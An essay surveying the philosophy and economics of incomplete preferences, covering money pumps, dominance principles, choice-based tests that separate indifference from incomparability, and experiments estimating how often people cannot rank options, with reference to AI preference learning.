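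Others defend taking the dollar. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that people should use stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are incomparable. According to *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, this principle requires you to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes you like better. The left box offers an even chance of A plus $1 or B plus $1, and the right box offers an even chance of A or B. The principle therefore favors the left box, even though A and B each come up on a different side of the coin in each box.

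A gamble with three equally likely cards shows a drawback of comparing options state by state. Suppose the person prefers a future G to both A and B, even if a dollar is added to A or B.

| Gamble | Red card | Blue card | Green card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | B and $1 | G |
| 2 | A | B | G |
| 3 | G | B | A |
| 4 | B | G | A |
| 5 | B | A | G |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 because of the dollars. Each later gamble swaps two prizes between equally likely cards. One of the two is always G, which the person can rank against the other, so gambles 2 to 5 all seem equally good. By transitivity, the person should prefer gamble 1 to gamble 5. But gamble 5 never gives them a worse prize than gamble 1 on any card.

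In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that the problem is general: any plausible theory that never lets people with incomplete preferences disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative will violate transitivity. This violation exposes them to further money pumps, although Doody thinks they are already vulnerable to some. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody builds on Hare's puzzle to show that no theory can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints.

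Prospectism also has a drawback. It allows any option that is best on at least one completion, so a person can rely on one completion to swap A+ for B and on another to swap B for A. The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a similar objection in 2015, which he called a weak money pump. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, avoids it with a refinement that uses the whole set of completions.

### A better lottery with no better prize

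Taking the dollar at least improves one of the possible prizes, but incomplete preferences can also favour a lottery when none of its prizes is better than any possible outcome of the alternative. This violates what Lederman calls negative dominance, the principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

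The coin toss between A and B breaks this principle. The person prefers the toss, at 5.5, to getting C for sure, at 5.4, yet they already know that they won't prefer the result to C.

Lederman proves more generally that negative dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete and there are enough different outcomes. The two principles don't conflict when preferences are complete, because a lottery with no prize better than C cannot have a higher expected utility than C.

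Someone who gives up negative dominance has to explain why the toss is attractive. One possible explanation is that, at every weight, at least one prize is better than C. A is better than C whenever liberty's weight is above 0.48, and B is better than C whenever it is below 0.52. If incomparability is a kind of vagueness, as Broome thinks, it is definitely true that A or B is better than C, but not definite which. Raz and Chang can't give this explanation if they hold that A and B are both definitely not better than C.

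The alternative is to keep negative dominance and give up independence, as Lederman's own theory does. The comparison between two options can then depend on something that would happen whichever one the person chose, such as the war in the earlier example.

### An argument from what is good for each person

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use negative dominance to argue that outcomes have a complete ranking. Their other main premise, Personal Good, implies that if one lottery is better than another for everyone, it is better overall.

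An example with two sisters shows how the principles work together. Under one plan, a coin toss makes both sisters lawyers or both musicians. Under the other, the toss decides which sister becomes a lawyer and which a musician. Each sister has an even chance of each career under either plan. If we add a small bonus to every career in the first plan, that plan is better for both sisters and so, by Personal Good, better overall.

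Negative dominance then requires at least one of its results to be better than one of the other plan's. If both sisters become lawyers with bonuses, rather than one lawyer and one musician, one sister is slightly better off and the other has a slightly improved legal career instead of a musical one. If those careers are incomparable, the first sister's small bonus seems too little to settle which result is better. The same holds if both become musicians. Anyone who accepts both principles therefore has to deny that the careers are incomparable.

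Tarsney and colleagues also give a more general argument that covers gaps that do not come from incomparable lives. Suppose the scores for A, B and C measure two people's wellbeing rather than liberty and security. A gives them 8 and 3, B gives them 3 and 8, and C gives each 5.4. If an even chance of 8 or 3 is as good for someone as a certain 5.5, the toss between A and B is better for both people than C. The toss is then better overall, so negative dominance implies that A or B is better than C.

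These arguments concern how good lives and outcomes are. They apply to a person's preferences only if that person cares about each individual's good in the way that Personal Good describes. An egalitarian may not, because C guarantees equality and the toss guarantees inequality. But anyone who rejects Personal Good has to accept that a lottery can be better for everyone without being better overall.

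Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability would more naturally reject negative dominance, especially if they explain incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. Deferentialists cannot reject it. If no possible result of a lottery is better than any result of the alternative, someone who knew how things would turn out would never prefer the lottery, so deferentialists have no reason to prefer it either. To keep both deferentialism and incomparability, they have to reject Personal Good.

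## Can choices alone tell incomparability from indifference?

A machine can account for gaps in a person's ranking of futures only if it can find them, whether or not it is rational to have such gaps. The machines Russell describes learn mostly from what people do, and someone who cannot rank two options often acts just like someone who finds them equally good.

### What a single choice shows

A person who has to choose between A and B and takes A may prefer A, be indifferent, or find the two incomparable. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, points out that a person with complete preferences could make any forced choice that an undecided person makes. If people never take an option when they prefer the alternative, the choice shows only that this person does not prefer B to A.

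### How third options help

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer can sometimes tell incomparability from indifference by watching what people choose when other options are available. The observer needs to know every option a person would be willing to choose from each menu, or set of available options, rather than just one pick. The table compares two people who both prefer A+ to A and would accept either A or B.

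| Menu | Accepts, if A and B are incomparable | Accepts, if indifferent between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A+, A | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ or B | A+ |
| A+, A, B | A+ or B | A+ |

The person in the middle column violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual test of consistent choice. Under the axiom, someone who accepts A from one menu containing both A and B must also accept A from any other menu containing both if they accept B from it. This person accepts A from the menu of A and B, but accepts B and rejects A when A+ is also available.

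Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one. It requires someone to accept A from a menu if, for each option they do accept from that menu, there is some menu containing that option from which they would accept A. This person never accepts A when A+ is available, so they can reject A from the menu of all three without violating the weaker axiom.

The two people also differ when A+ is available. The indifferent person rejects both A and B, while the other person rejects only A. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices instead of judgments. Ribeiro (2016) uses it to define behavioural indifference in *Preordens Regulares e Indiferença Comportamental*. Two options are behaviourally indifferent if replacing one with the other in any menu never changes whether the person accepts the option in that place or which of the remaining options they accept.

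The test works only if the right third option is available. Suppose the only other future is Z, which the person likes less than A and less than B. They accept A or B from any menu and reject Z whenever either is there, whether A and B are equal or incomparable to them. Eliaz and Ok's theory then counts the person as indifferent, because it assumes that preferences are regular, meaning that two options are incomparable only if the person ranks some third option against one of them but not against the other.

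*Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), Ribeiro's article with Gil Riella, shows that this assumption does not limit which choices the theory can explain. Whenever an incomplete preference explains someone's choices, exactly one regular preference also explains them. This is the one with the fewest gaps, so assuming regularity means treating two options as indifferent whenever transitivity allows it. If nobody offers Sartre's student a slightly safer route to England, or some other option that separates the two, the theory treats him as indifferent between going to England and staying with his mother.

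The economist Georgios Gerasimou notes in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) that the theory would predict the same choices if we called every tie (indifference) a gap (incomparability). Ribeiro adds that we could also call every gap a tie if we don't require indifference to be transitive, as Savage did with "is not preferred to". Van Hees and colleagues reached the same limit when they studied people's judgments.

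A coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of 50 grains of sugar prefers a cup with 200 grains to one with 100, but not to one with 150. Eliaz and Ok's test therefore labels the cups with 100 and 150 grains incomparable, even though they taste the same to the drinker.

### Choices that vary

People rarely list everything they would accept, but an observer can offer them the same menu many times and record how often they choose each option. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) extends the test to such records by counting an option as acceptable if the person ever chooses it.

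Suppose someone always chooses A+, a slightly improved A, over A, but chooses B half the time when it is paired with either one. This is the small-improvement pattern as it appears in choice frequencies. An incomplete ranking easily explains it, but indifference within a total ranking cannot.

However, the test doesn't take into account how often someone chooses each option. If someone takes A+ over A 99 times in 100, A still counts as acceptable, although the one choice of A was probably a mistake or a change of mood. Someone who occasionally chooses every option from every menu passes as indifferent between everything. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore describe passing the test as "necessary, but not sufficient". They also consider people who have a complete ranking but occasionally try something they rank lower to see what it is like.

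### Fifty, ninety and fifty-five per cent

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard model in preference learning, uses how often people choose one option over another. It gives each option x a score r(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is 1/(1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))). The odds of choosing A+ over B must therefore equal the odds of choosing A+ over A times the odds of choosing A over B.

Suppose a person chooses A over B half the time, and A+ over A 90 per cent of the time. The odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A+ over B, or 90 per cent. If the person chooses A+ over B only 55 per cent of the time, the actual odds are about 1.2 to 1. With 100 choices from each pair, chance could not plausibly explain a gap this large, so the model is wrong about this person. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison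 Data?*, prove that fitting the model anyway yields only the probabilities closest to the actual ones that the model allows.

Incomparability would explain the numbers. In the earlier example, the person accepts every weight on liberty from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose they settle each choice by picking one of these weights at random, and take the wrong option by accident one time in ten. They would then choose A over B 50 per cent of the time, A+ over A 90 per cent, and A+ over B 55 per cent.

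But someone with a total ranking could produce the same numbers. Such a person might always give liberty a weight of 0.5, so that A and B are both worth 5.5 and A+ is worth 5.75, but misjudge how good each future would be. If they overestimate how much they would enjoy the liberty in A, they also overestimate it in A+, so the error mostly cancels out when they compare those two, but not when they compare either one with B. The third row of the table assumes that errors in these comparisons are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 0.195 points between A+ and A, and 2 points between either of them and B.

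| Explanation | A over B | A+ over A | A+ over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Incomplete ranking, with a random weight and occasional slips | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Total ranking, with correlated errors | 50% | 90% | 55% |
| Total ranking, with Tversky's similarity effect | 50% | 90% | 55% |

The last row uses elimination by aspects, a model that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1972. A person picks one attractive aspect at random, with more important aspects more likely to be picked, and discards any option that lacks it. Aspects that two options share don't affect the choice between them, so a small advantage matters more between similar options than between dissimilar ones. Suppose A and A+ share aspects with a total importance of 35. A has another aspect worth 1, A+ has one worth 9, and B has quite different aspects worth 36. The person chooses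 A over B with probability 36/72, A+ over A with probability 9/10, and A+ over B with probability 44/80. These are the observed frequencies, even though the totals (44 for A+, 36 for A and 36 for B) rank all three options. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) cites Tversky's view that how often people choose an option depends on how hard the comparison is, as well as on the utilities.

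Testing larger improvements might not help much in telling the two people apart. If we raised both of A's scores by one point, the person with the incomplete ranking would choose A over B 70 per cent of the time, and the person with correlated errors would do so 69 per cent of the time.

The person might instead have a total ranking every day, but with a weight on liberty that drifts between 0.3 and 0.7. If each weight is equally likely and this person makes mistakes as often as the person with the incomplete ranking, both will choose with the same frequencies from every menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that the problem is general, since both Tversky's model and the common model that adds random errors to a single utility function are consistent with choosing among unbeaten options under an incomplete preference.

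### Paying to wait

People who are forced to choose between two options can't show that they find them incomparable. Danan therefore lets them postpone the choice. He assumes that people are undecided between two options exactly when they would rather postpone than commit to either now. An indifferent person might also postpone, since they lose nothing by waiting, so he adds a small bonus for choosing immediately, which an indifferent person would take.

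Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, illustrates this with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Gerasimou considers two other reasons for postponing a choice, that the options are unattractive or that there are too many of them. Neither explains why Schelling left, since he found both encyclopedias attractive and two options are hardly enough to overwhelm anyone.

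In Gerasimou's theory, people choose an option only if they like it at least as much as everything else on the menu, and otherwise wait. They are indifferent between two options if, whenever both are available, they accept both or neither. They are undecided if they never accept either one when both are available. Unlike Eliaz and Ok's test, this one doesn't need a third option. It also doesn't allow indifference to be relabelled as indecision, because people would then wait where they actually choose.

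However, people who have a preference may still wait because they hope to learn more, want to keep their options open, or expect to blame themselves if the choice turns out badly. Others may have no preference but choose anyway because the drawbacks of waiting are too great. Choices between whole futures are even harder to interpret, because a person who postpones choosing is already living through the beginning of one of them.

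### Choosing both, or tossing a coin

Gerasimou's 2021 paper describes an experiment that lets people select several options from the same menu. At the end, the experimenter draws one menu at random and the participant chooses from it again. They keep all their cash if they choose something they selected before, and lose some of it otherwise. If they selected everything, they receive one of the options at random. Selecting everything is therefore risky for anyone who likes one option less than another, but an indifferent person loses nothing by it.

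An undecided person may also select both A and B, so selecting both is compatible with indifference and with incomparability. To tell the two apart, the observer still needs to see choices involving third options, or must also let people pay to wait. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) allows both multiple selections and postponement in one part of its experiment.

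Coin tosses give another clue. Someone who is indifferent between A and B does not care if a coin decides, so a person who pays for a coin toss, or turns down a small bonus for accepting one, is not indifferent. But either choice may have nothing to do with incomparability. Sartre's student might refuse a coin toss simply because he thinks it is the wrong way to decide whether to leave his mother. A person who pays for one might be hedging, because someone with complete preferences may prefer a mixture of two risky options to either one.

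Halevy and colleagues devised an experiment that can rule out hedging. Participants bet on which of two shapes is larger, the left or the right. For each bet, they also consider lotteries with known chances of winning the same prize, and give the range of chances for which they would accept an even mixture of the bet and the lottery. Suppose someone gives a range of 45 to 55 per cent for both bets, and take a lottery with a 54 per cent chance:

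1. If the person has complete preferences, they like an even mixture of the left bet and the lottery at least as much as the lottery alone. The same is true of the right bet.
2. Someone who likes to hedge must then like an even mixture of those two mixtures at least as much as the lottery.
3. One of the two bets always wins, so an even mixture of them wins half the time. The combined mixture therefore wins 52 per cent of the time.

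This person would have to like a 52 per cent chance of the prize at least as much as a 54 per cent chance, which is absurd for anyone who wants the prize. So hedging with complete preferences cannot explain the answers, while incomplete preferences can. But the argument depends on everyone wanting to win. The experiment detects uncertainty about which shape is larger, and the method does not carry over directly to A and B, where the person is uncertain about what they want.

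### Slow answers, reversals and direct reports

Slow answers suggest that a comparison is hard, but they don't show why. In drift-diffusion models, which psychologists use to explain response times, a person gathers evidence until it clearly favours one option. A choice between two options of almost equal value therefore takes a long time even for someone with a total ranking. Gerasimou found that people who took longer also chose less consistently, and he suggests several other explanations, including differences in cognitive ability and a tendency to second-guess.

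Reversals, in which a person switches between the same two options, are more informative if they fit the small-improvement pattern. The economist Michael Mandler proposed a similar test in 2009, based on trades like those in Chang's money pump. Transitive indifference cannot explain why someone would swap A+ for B and then B for A, so he concludes that the person was undecided in at least one of the swaps. But an observer who sees only the swaps cannot rule out a change of taste, a mistake or a difference too small to notice. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues found that people reverse themselves less when they can pay to postpone the choice, which suggests that some reversals come from forcing undecided people to choose.

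A questionnaire can offer "equally good" and "I can't compare them" as separate answers. People may choose the second to avoid the effort of thinking, or the first when they mean only that the options are roughly equal. Halevy and colleagues are wary of such reports because respondents gain nothing by answering truthfully. A follow-up question can check some of them. Someone who reports that A and B are exactly equal should take whichever one comes with a small bonus, and if they still hesitate, the report was probably wrong.

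### What each kind of data can identify

Choices alone do not distinguish incomparability from indifference. They sometimes can when combined with an assumption about what people do when they have no preference, and the table shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

| Data | Assumption | What an observer can identify |
|---|---|---|
| One forced choice | People never take an option if they prefer the other | That the person does not prefer the rejected option |
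| Every acceptable option from every menu | People accept exactly the options that nothing beats | All strict preferences |
| The same | Preferences are also transitive | Incomparability, but only where a third option separates the pair |
| Frequencies of choice | The Bradley–Terry model is true | The differences between utilities, with no room for gaps |
| Choices with a costly option to wait | People wait exactly when no option is at least as good as all the others | Preference, indifference and incomparability |

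Some choices can refute these assumptions. For example, someone who accepts A and B together from one menu but postpones when those are the only two options does not fit Gerasimou's theory. But checking is harder without completeness. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (2025), Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro show that when an observer cannot choose the menus, testing whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference becomes computationally hard and may require infinitely many observations.

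Most of these data do not exist for whole futures. Nobody chooses between the same two futures a hundred times, or chooses again when a slightly better version of one is available. An observer must either ask people what they would choose and rely on hypothetical answers, or study smaller choices and assume that people treat whole futures the same way.

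## How often do people turn out to have incomplete preferences?

When people compare simple gambles for money, about four in ten say at least once that they can't rank two of them, but they say so in only about 3 per cent of comparisons. Other experiments have found incomplete preferences in as few as 10 per cent of people and as many as 87 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in the questions people faced and in what the experimenters counted as an incomplete preference.

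### Asking people directly

The 3 per cent figure comes from Nielsen and Rigotti, who let people report gaps in their preferences themselves. They recruited 639 people online for their main experiment, and more than 1,300 in all. Participants compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day in three days' time would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 for any other word. Another paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Each person compared each of these two with the same 25 gambles. For each pair, they could rank one gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know.

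It is difficult to reward an honest "I don't know". If the experimenters tossed a coin to settle those pairs, people who wanted to hedge would give the same answer. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn what they liked and choose for them. It worked in three steps:

1. The algorithm discards every pair that the person could not rank.
2. From the other answers, it estimates how much risk the person is willing to take.
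3. It predicts which of two new gambles the person would choose, and the person receives that gamble.

A guess could therefore give the algorithm false information, which answering "I don't know" would avoid. This version has to assign everyone a complete ranking to pay them, so some participants faced a different algorithm that did not require one. Those participants answered in much the same way as the others.

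Thirty-nine per cent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once. They gave that answer for 3.3 of the 50 pairs on average, and the most undecided person gave it for 17. These answers were concentrated in a minority of participants. If everyone had been equally likely to answer "I don't know", about three-quarters would have done so at least once.

Participants seem to have distinguished "I don't know" from "exactly the same". When they compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent called the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent answered "I don't know". Gambles that they called the same also tended to have similar payoffs, while gambles that they could not rank were further apart.

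Halevy and colleagues object that this payment scheme did not guarantee that answering honestly was in participants' interest. Someone who preferred a coin toss to either gamble could not teach the algorithm this, and might have answered "I don't know" instead. The incentive was also weak, because only one participant in ten received a bonus. But misunderstanding may have kept some participants from reporting gaps in their preferences. The 27 per cent who clicked to read more about the algorithm were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a gap.

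In a harder version with 200 new participants, 76 per cent reported a gap. However, the questions were harder because they left out information. In one pair, both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb. If it was a verb, one paid x dollars and the other paid y, and participants did not know either amount. Thirty-six per cent could not rank these gambles. Two other pairs had payoffs such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1), and about half the participants could not rank those. This is good evidence that people will admit to not knowing, but they lacked facts that someone watching Russell's two films would have, namely the values of x and y.

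Nielsen and Rigotti also review earlier estimates. In the 1980s, Michèle Cohen and colleagues gave participants an "I do not know" option, and about 10 per cent were undecided. In 2015, Robin Cubitt and colleagues had participants compare a gamble with a sure payment that rose in small steps down a list, and mark the rows where they were unsure. They found that 87 per cent were unsure of at least one preference.

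A list like this always passes through the region where the two options are hardest to rank, so it can find gaps that a set of scattered pairs would miss. Aumann's drinker, choosing between cocoa and a lottery over coffee and tea, would be sure at both ends of such a list and might be unsure in the middle. However, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* that Cubitt's participants would have received the same reward whether they marked a wide range or a narrow one.

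### Unsure of the odds, or of what they want

People who can't rank two gambles on a verb may be unsure how likely the verb is (incomplete beliefs) or may not have settled how much risk to take (incomplete tastes). Nielsen and Rigotti asked participants how likely they thought a verb was and whether they were certain of that figure. Of those who were uncertain, 43 per cent had reported a gap, compared with 36 per cent of those who were certain, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Uncertain participants who gave wider ranges of probabilities were no more likely to report gaps.

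About 300 new participants then compared the same gambles with known odds, which the experimenters set at either one-third or one-half by drawing a card. Of these participants, 37 per cent reported a gap, almost the same share as before. Knowing the odds cut the share of unranked pairs from 3 to 2 per cent among people who put the chance near one-half, but made no clear difference among those who put it near one-third. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes.

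That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. Telling people the odds removes one reason to hesitate, but it leaves others besides their tastes. For example, someone might answer "I don't know" because they find it tedious to weigh a one-in-three chance of $2 against a two-in-three chance of $14.

Other experiments show that uncertain odds can also produce gaps in preferences. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl had people choose between lotteries with known odds and a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn whose mix of colours they didn't know. Participants could also let a random device choose for them. About half behaved as a version of Bewley's theory of incomplete beliefs predicts, and the experimenters ruled out mistakes, distorted probabilities and intransitive indifference as explanations.

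People might also use the random device to hedge, so Cettolin and Riedl measured how much participants would pay for it. They assumed that someone with complete preferences who wanted to hedge would pay at least a little, and took a refusal to pay anything as a sign of incomplete preferences.

Halevy and colleagues separated these explanations more fully in their experiment with bets on which of two shapes is larger. Each of the 218 participants faced 12 pairs of shapes, including three easy pairs to check attention. In 63 per cent of rounds, people chose to randomise between the two bets. Indifference explained 32 per cent of these cases, and a taste for hedging could explain another 38 per cent. No complete preference of the very general kinds they considered could explain the remaining 30 per cent, or 19 per cent of all rounds.

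The experimenters treat this 30 per cent as a minimum, because incomplete preferences may also have produced some of the answers that complete preferences could explain. The figure falls to 26 per cent when the easy pairs and the people who failed any of them are excluded, so carelessness accounts for only a small part of it.

Two of the pairs had nearly the same areas, but one consisted of squares and the other of rectangles. A person can compare two squares by judging only one length for each, whereas one rectangle can be taller and the other wider.

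| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| People who bet on the larger shape | 58% | 55% |
| People who gave each bet exactly a 50 per cent chance | 50% | 18% |
| People who gave a range of chances for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Answers that neither indifference nor hedging explains | 19% | 28% |

People were about equally good at finding the larger shape in both pairs, but they more often treated the squares as tied and more often treated the rectangles as impossible to rank. If the same happens with tastes, people should more often be unable to rank options that differ in more ways, even when the better option is no harder to identify.

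Bewley's theory fits the answers well on average. Under the theory, someone who thinks the left shape has a 40 to 55 per cent chance of being larger should give the right shape 45 to 60 per cent. The four ends of these ranges should average 50 per cent, however wide the ranges are. In 51 per cent of the rounds in which people gave a range, the average was between 49 and 51 per cent. The most common theories that keep preferences complete require the upper ends of the two ranges to add up to no more than 100 per cent, but on average they added up to 126 per cent. Halevy and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory.

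### Contradictory choices

Nielsen and Rigotti also had participants rank the same gambles without the options "exactly the same" and "I don't know". In 14 per cent of the pairs for which people had stated a preference, they now chose the other gamble. Ninety-five per cent of participants did this at least once. These reversals may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they did not know they had. If so, 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences, including those who reported a gap directly.

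Occasional mistakes could explain the 95 per cent figure. A typical participant stated about 45 preferences, so someone who made mistakes on only 6 or 7 per cent of them would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Mistakes were probably more common than that. When one gamble paid more than another whatever the word turned out to be, people failed to rank it higher 11 per cent of the time.

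A better argument for this interpretation is that the pairs on which more people reversed their choices were also the ones more people said they couldn't rank, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of pairs. Some pairs are evidently harder for many people, but people with complete preferences who sometimes make mistakes would also reverse themselves most often when two gambles were almost equally good.

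Forcing people to choose also made their answers less consistent. About 4 per cent of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7 per cent of the preferences people stated when they could decline to rank a pair. Counting ties raises the second figure to 3.3 per cent, which removes most of the difference.

*Ever since Ellsberg* tests for contradictions in a different set of choices. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided a budget between three accounts, only one of which would pay out. They knew the chance that one account would pay out but not the chances for the other two, and prices changed from round to round. Choices contradict each other if someone chooses allocation A when B costs less, and later chooses B when A is affordable. Nobody who always wants more money and has a complete preference between A and B would do this.

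All but 20 of the participants contradicted themselves in this way at least once, though half of them did so four times or fewer. Twenty-five people also made longer cycles of choices in which no two choices directly contradicted each other. The paper attributes the direct contradictions to incompleteness and the longer cycles to intransitivity. Everyone with a longer cycle also had direct contradictions, so no one in these data showed intransitivity without incompleteness.

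Both were usually mild. For half the participants, shrinking each budget by 3.6 per cent or less would have removed every contradiction. A similar experiment in which 168 people knew all the odds gave almost the same results, which again suggests that uncertain odds are not the main cause.

But these participants had no way to say they were undecided. The paper's interpretation assumes that people make no mistakes and that their tastes stay the same for 50 rounds. If either assumption is false, the 87 per cent who contradicted themselves may include many people with complete preferences. The other 13 per cent may have had incomplete preferences that never led to a contradiction.

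### Paying to wait

In 2006, Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer ran one of the first economic experiments on incomplete preferences. As Halevy and colleagues describe it, participants could postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure payment, which let the experimenters measure the range of payments that people could not rank against the lottery.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tried the same idea with real goods. They offered students at the University of St Andrews five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Participants saw every possible menu of two to five headsets. Some had to choose from each menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each person, who made a final choice from it. One person in four received the headset they had chosen.

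According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 35 per cent of people who could defer choosing did so. People who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. Gerasimou's theory, in which undecided people wait, explained most deferrers' choices better than ordinary utility maximisation did. Deferrers also scored higher on an indecisiveness questionnaire.

There were other reasons to wait, however. In the first version of the experiment, participants knew they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so waiting could give them information. The second version removed that opportunity. In both versions, a winner who changed their mind paid far more than one who had waited (£6 rather than 50p in the second version), so someone who had a preference but worried it might change also had reason to wait.

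Waiting also cost less than the stated 50p suggests, because people paid it only if they won a headset and the draw picked that menu out of 26. The expected cost of waiting was about half a penny. In theory this is enough to stop an indifferent person from waiting, but people may not have noticed it.

Gerasimou let participants select several options from a menu, which supplies the lists of acceptable options that Eliaz and Ok's criterion needs. People in the forced-choice treatment had to select at least one option, while those in the free-choice treatment could also avoid or delay choosing at a small expected cost. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), an earlier version of the work, describes the options as six pairs of £10 gift cards for local supermarkets, coffee shops, restaurants and a bookshop. Each person saw 50 menus of two to four pairs.

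In the published results, utility maximisation best explained the choices of 33 per cent of participants, and a model of incomplete preferences best explained those of 22 per cent. No model explained the other 45 per cent well. Among the people whose choices a model did explain well, about two in five seemed to have incomplete preferences, even between gift cards of equal value. Many of them also showed the predicted difference between indifference and indecision. Gerasimou reports this as the first direct evidence of that difference.

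Exact ties were also common, although philosophers often treat them as rare because any small improvement should break one. The gift cards in one pair may be as useful to someone as those in another, and a person who has no use for a bookshop can be truly indifferent between two versions of a reward they would spend on groceries anyway. A method that counted every tie as a gap would therefore greatly overstate incompleteness.

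### Two patients and one kidney

People leave far more pairs undecided when the choice is a moral one. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first survey, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions, while 62 others could also leave the decision to a coin toss. The table counts votes for the more popular and less popular patient in each question.

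| Group | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 (83%) | 149 (17%) | not available |
| Could leave it undecided | 581 (62%) | 74 (8%) | 275 (30%) |

If the undecided answers had been ties that people broke at random when they had to choose, the more popular patients would have received about 77 per cent of the first group's votes. They received 83 per cent, and McElfresh and colleagues found that chance could not plausibly explain the difference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, forcing a choice would have turned about 71 per cent of the undecided answers into votes for the more popular patient.

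The undecided answers were not all ties, but they were not all gaps in people's preferences either. The option read "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and someone could choose it to give both patients a fair chance, even if they would pick the younger patient when forced. Others may not want to be responsible for the decision. McElfresh and colleagues assume that people have a utility function and are undecided for other reasons.

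In a second survey, 132 people answered 40 questions each, and 106 of them were undecided at least once. These choices were hypothetical, so nobody gained by thinking hard about them. The 30 per cent rate in the first survey is about ten times the rate for money gambles. But we don't know why people wanted a coin toss, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to incomparability.

### From gift cards to whole futures

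Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked about something much closer to a whole future. They surveyed 2,050 Dutch adults about their own lives, described in terms of income, health and social relations. Respondents compared their current situation with others in which they had perfect health and social relations but a different income.

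Someone in poor health who earns €2,500 a month might prefer their present life to perfect health on €1,000, and prefer perfect health on €2,000 to their present life, but be unable to say which they prefer when the income with perfect health is between those amounts. Twenty-six per cent of respondents answered "Don't know" to at least one comparison. These respondents took longer to answer and usually became undecided early in the series, so boredom is an unlikely explanation.

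The gaps in people's preferences were wide enough to affect who counted as badly off. Burone and Decancq measured each person's well-being as the income at which a life with perfect health and social relations would be as good as their present life. For undecided people, this was a range of incomes. Of the people in the bottom tenth when ranked by the lower end of the range, only 42 per cent were still there when ranked by the upper end.

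We can't compare the 26 per cent directly with the 39 per cent for money gambles, because the surveys asked different numbers of questions and a person who answers more questions has more chances to be undecided. We also can't infer from either figure what share of all possible futures a person could rank, because no experiment has tried to sample pairs of whole futures at random.

The experiments could exaggerate how incomplete people's preferences over whole futures are. Some of the gaps they found, such as those involving the hidden payoffs, would disappear if people knew more. Others may disappear if people think longer. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment as they worked out what they liked. Experimenters also tend to pick options that are hard to rank. Nielsen and Rigotti chose many of their gambles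 for this reason, and the headsets and gift cards were all worth about the same. Many pairs of futures would be much easier to rank because one would be far better than the other.

Other features of the experiments probably hide gaps in people's preferences. The outcomes of money gambles are all in dollars, so a person who can't decide how much risk to take can still use a simple rule, such as choosing the higher average payoff. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that some participants did something like this. When only a few dollars are at stake, a rough rule is good enough, and people may hardly notice that they are using it in place of a preference. Sartre's student has no such rule for weighing his mother against his country, and would have much more reason to worry about using one.

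Futures also differ in far more ways than gambles do, since they can offer different combinations of liberty, security, health and friendship. The unranked gambles tended to be further apart than the tied ones, and the rectangles produced more gaps than the squares even though the two shapes were about equally hard to judge. Both results suggest that gaps become more common when options differ more or in more respects, as long as neither is clearly better.

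Some of these biases raise the estimate and others lower it. If pairs of futures were picked at random, one future might well be clearly better in most of them. But people need the most help with pairs in which each future has some large advantage, and for those pairs the 3 per cent found with money gambles is probably much too low.

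## What does an AI learn from people who cannot compare the options?

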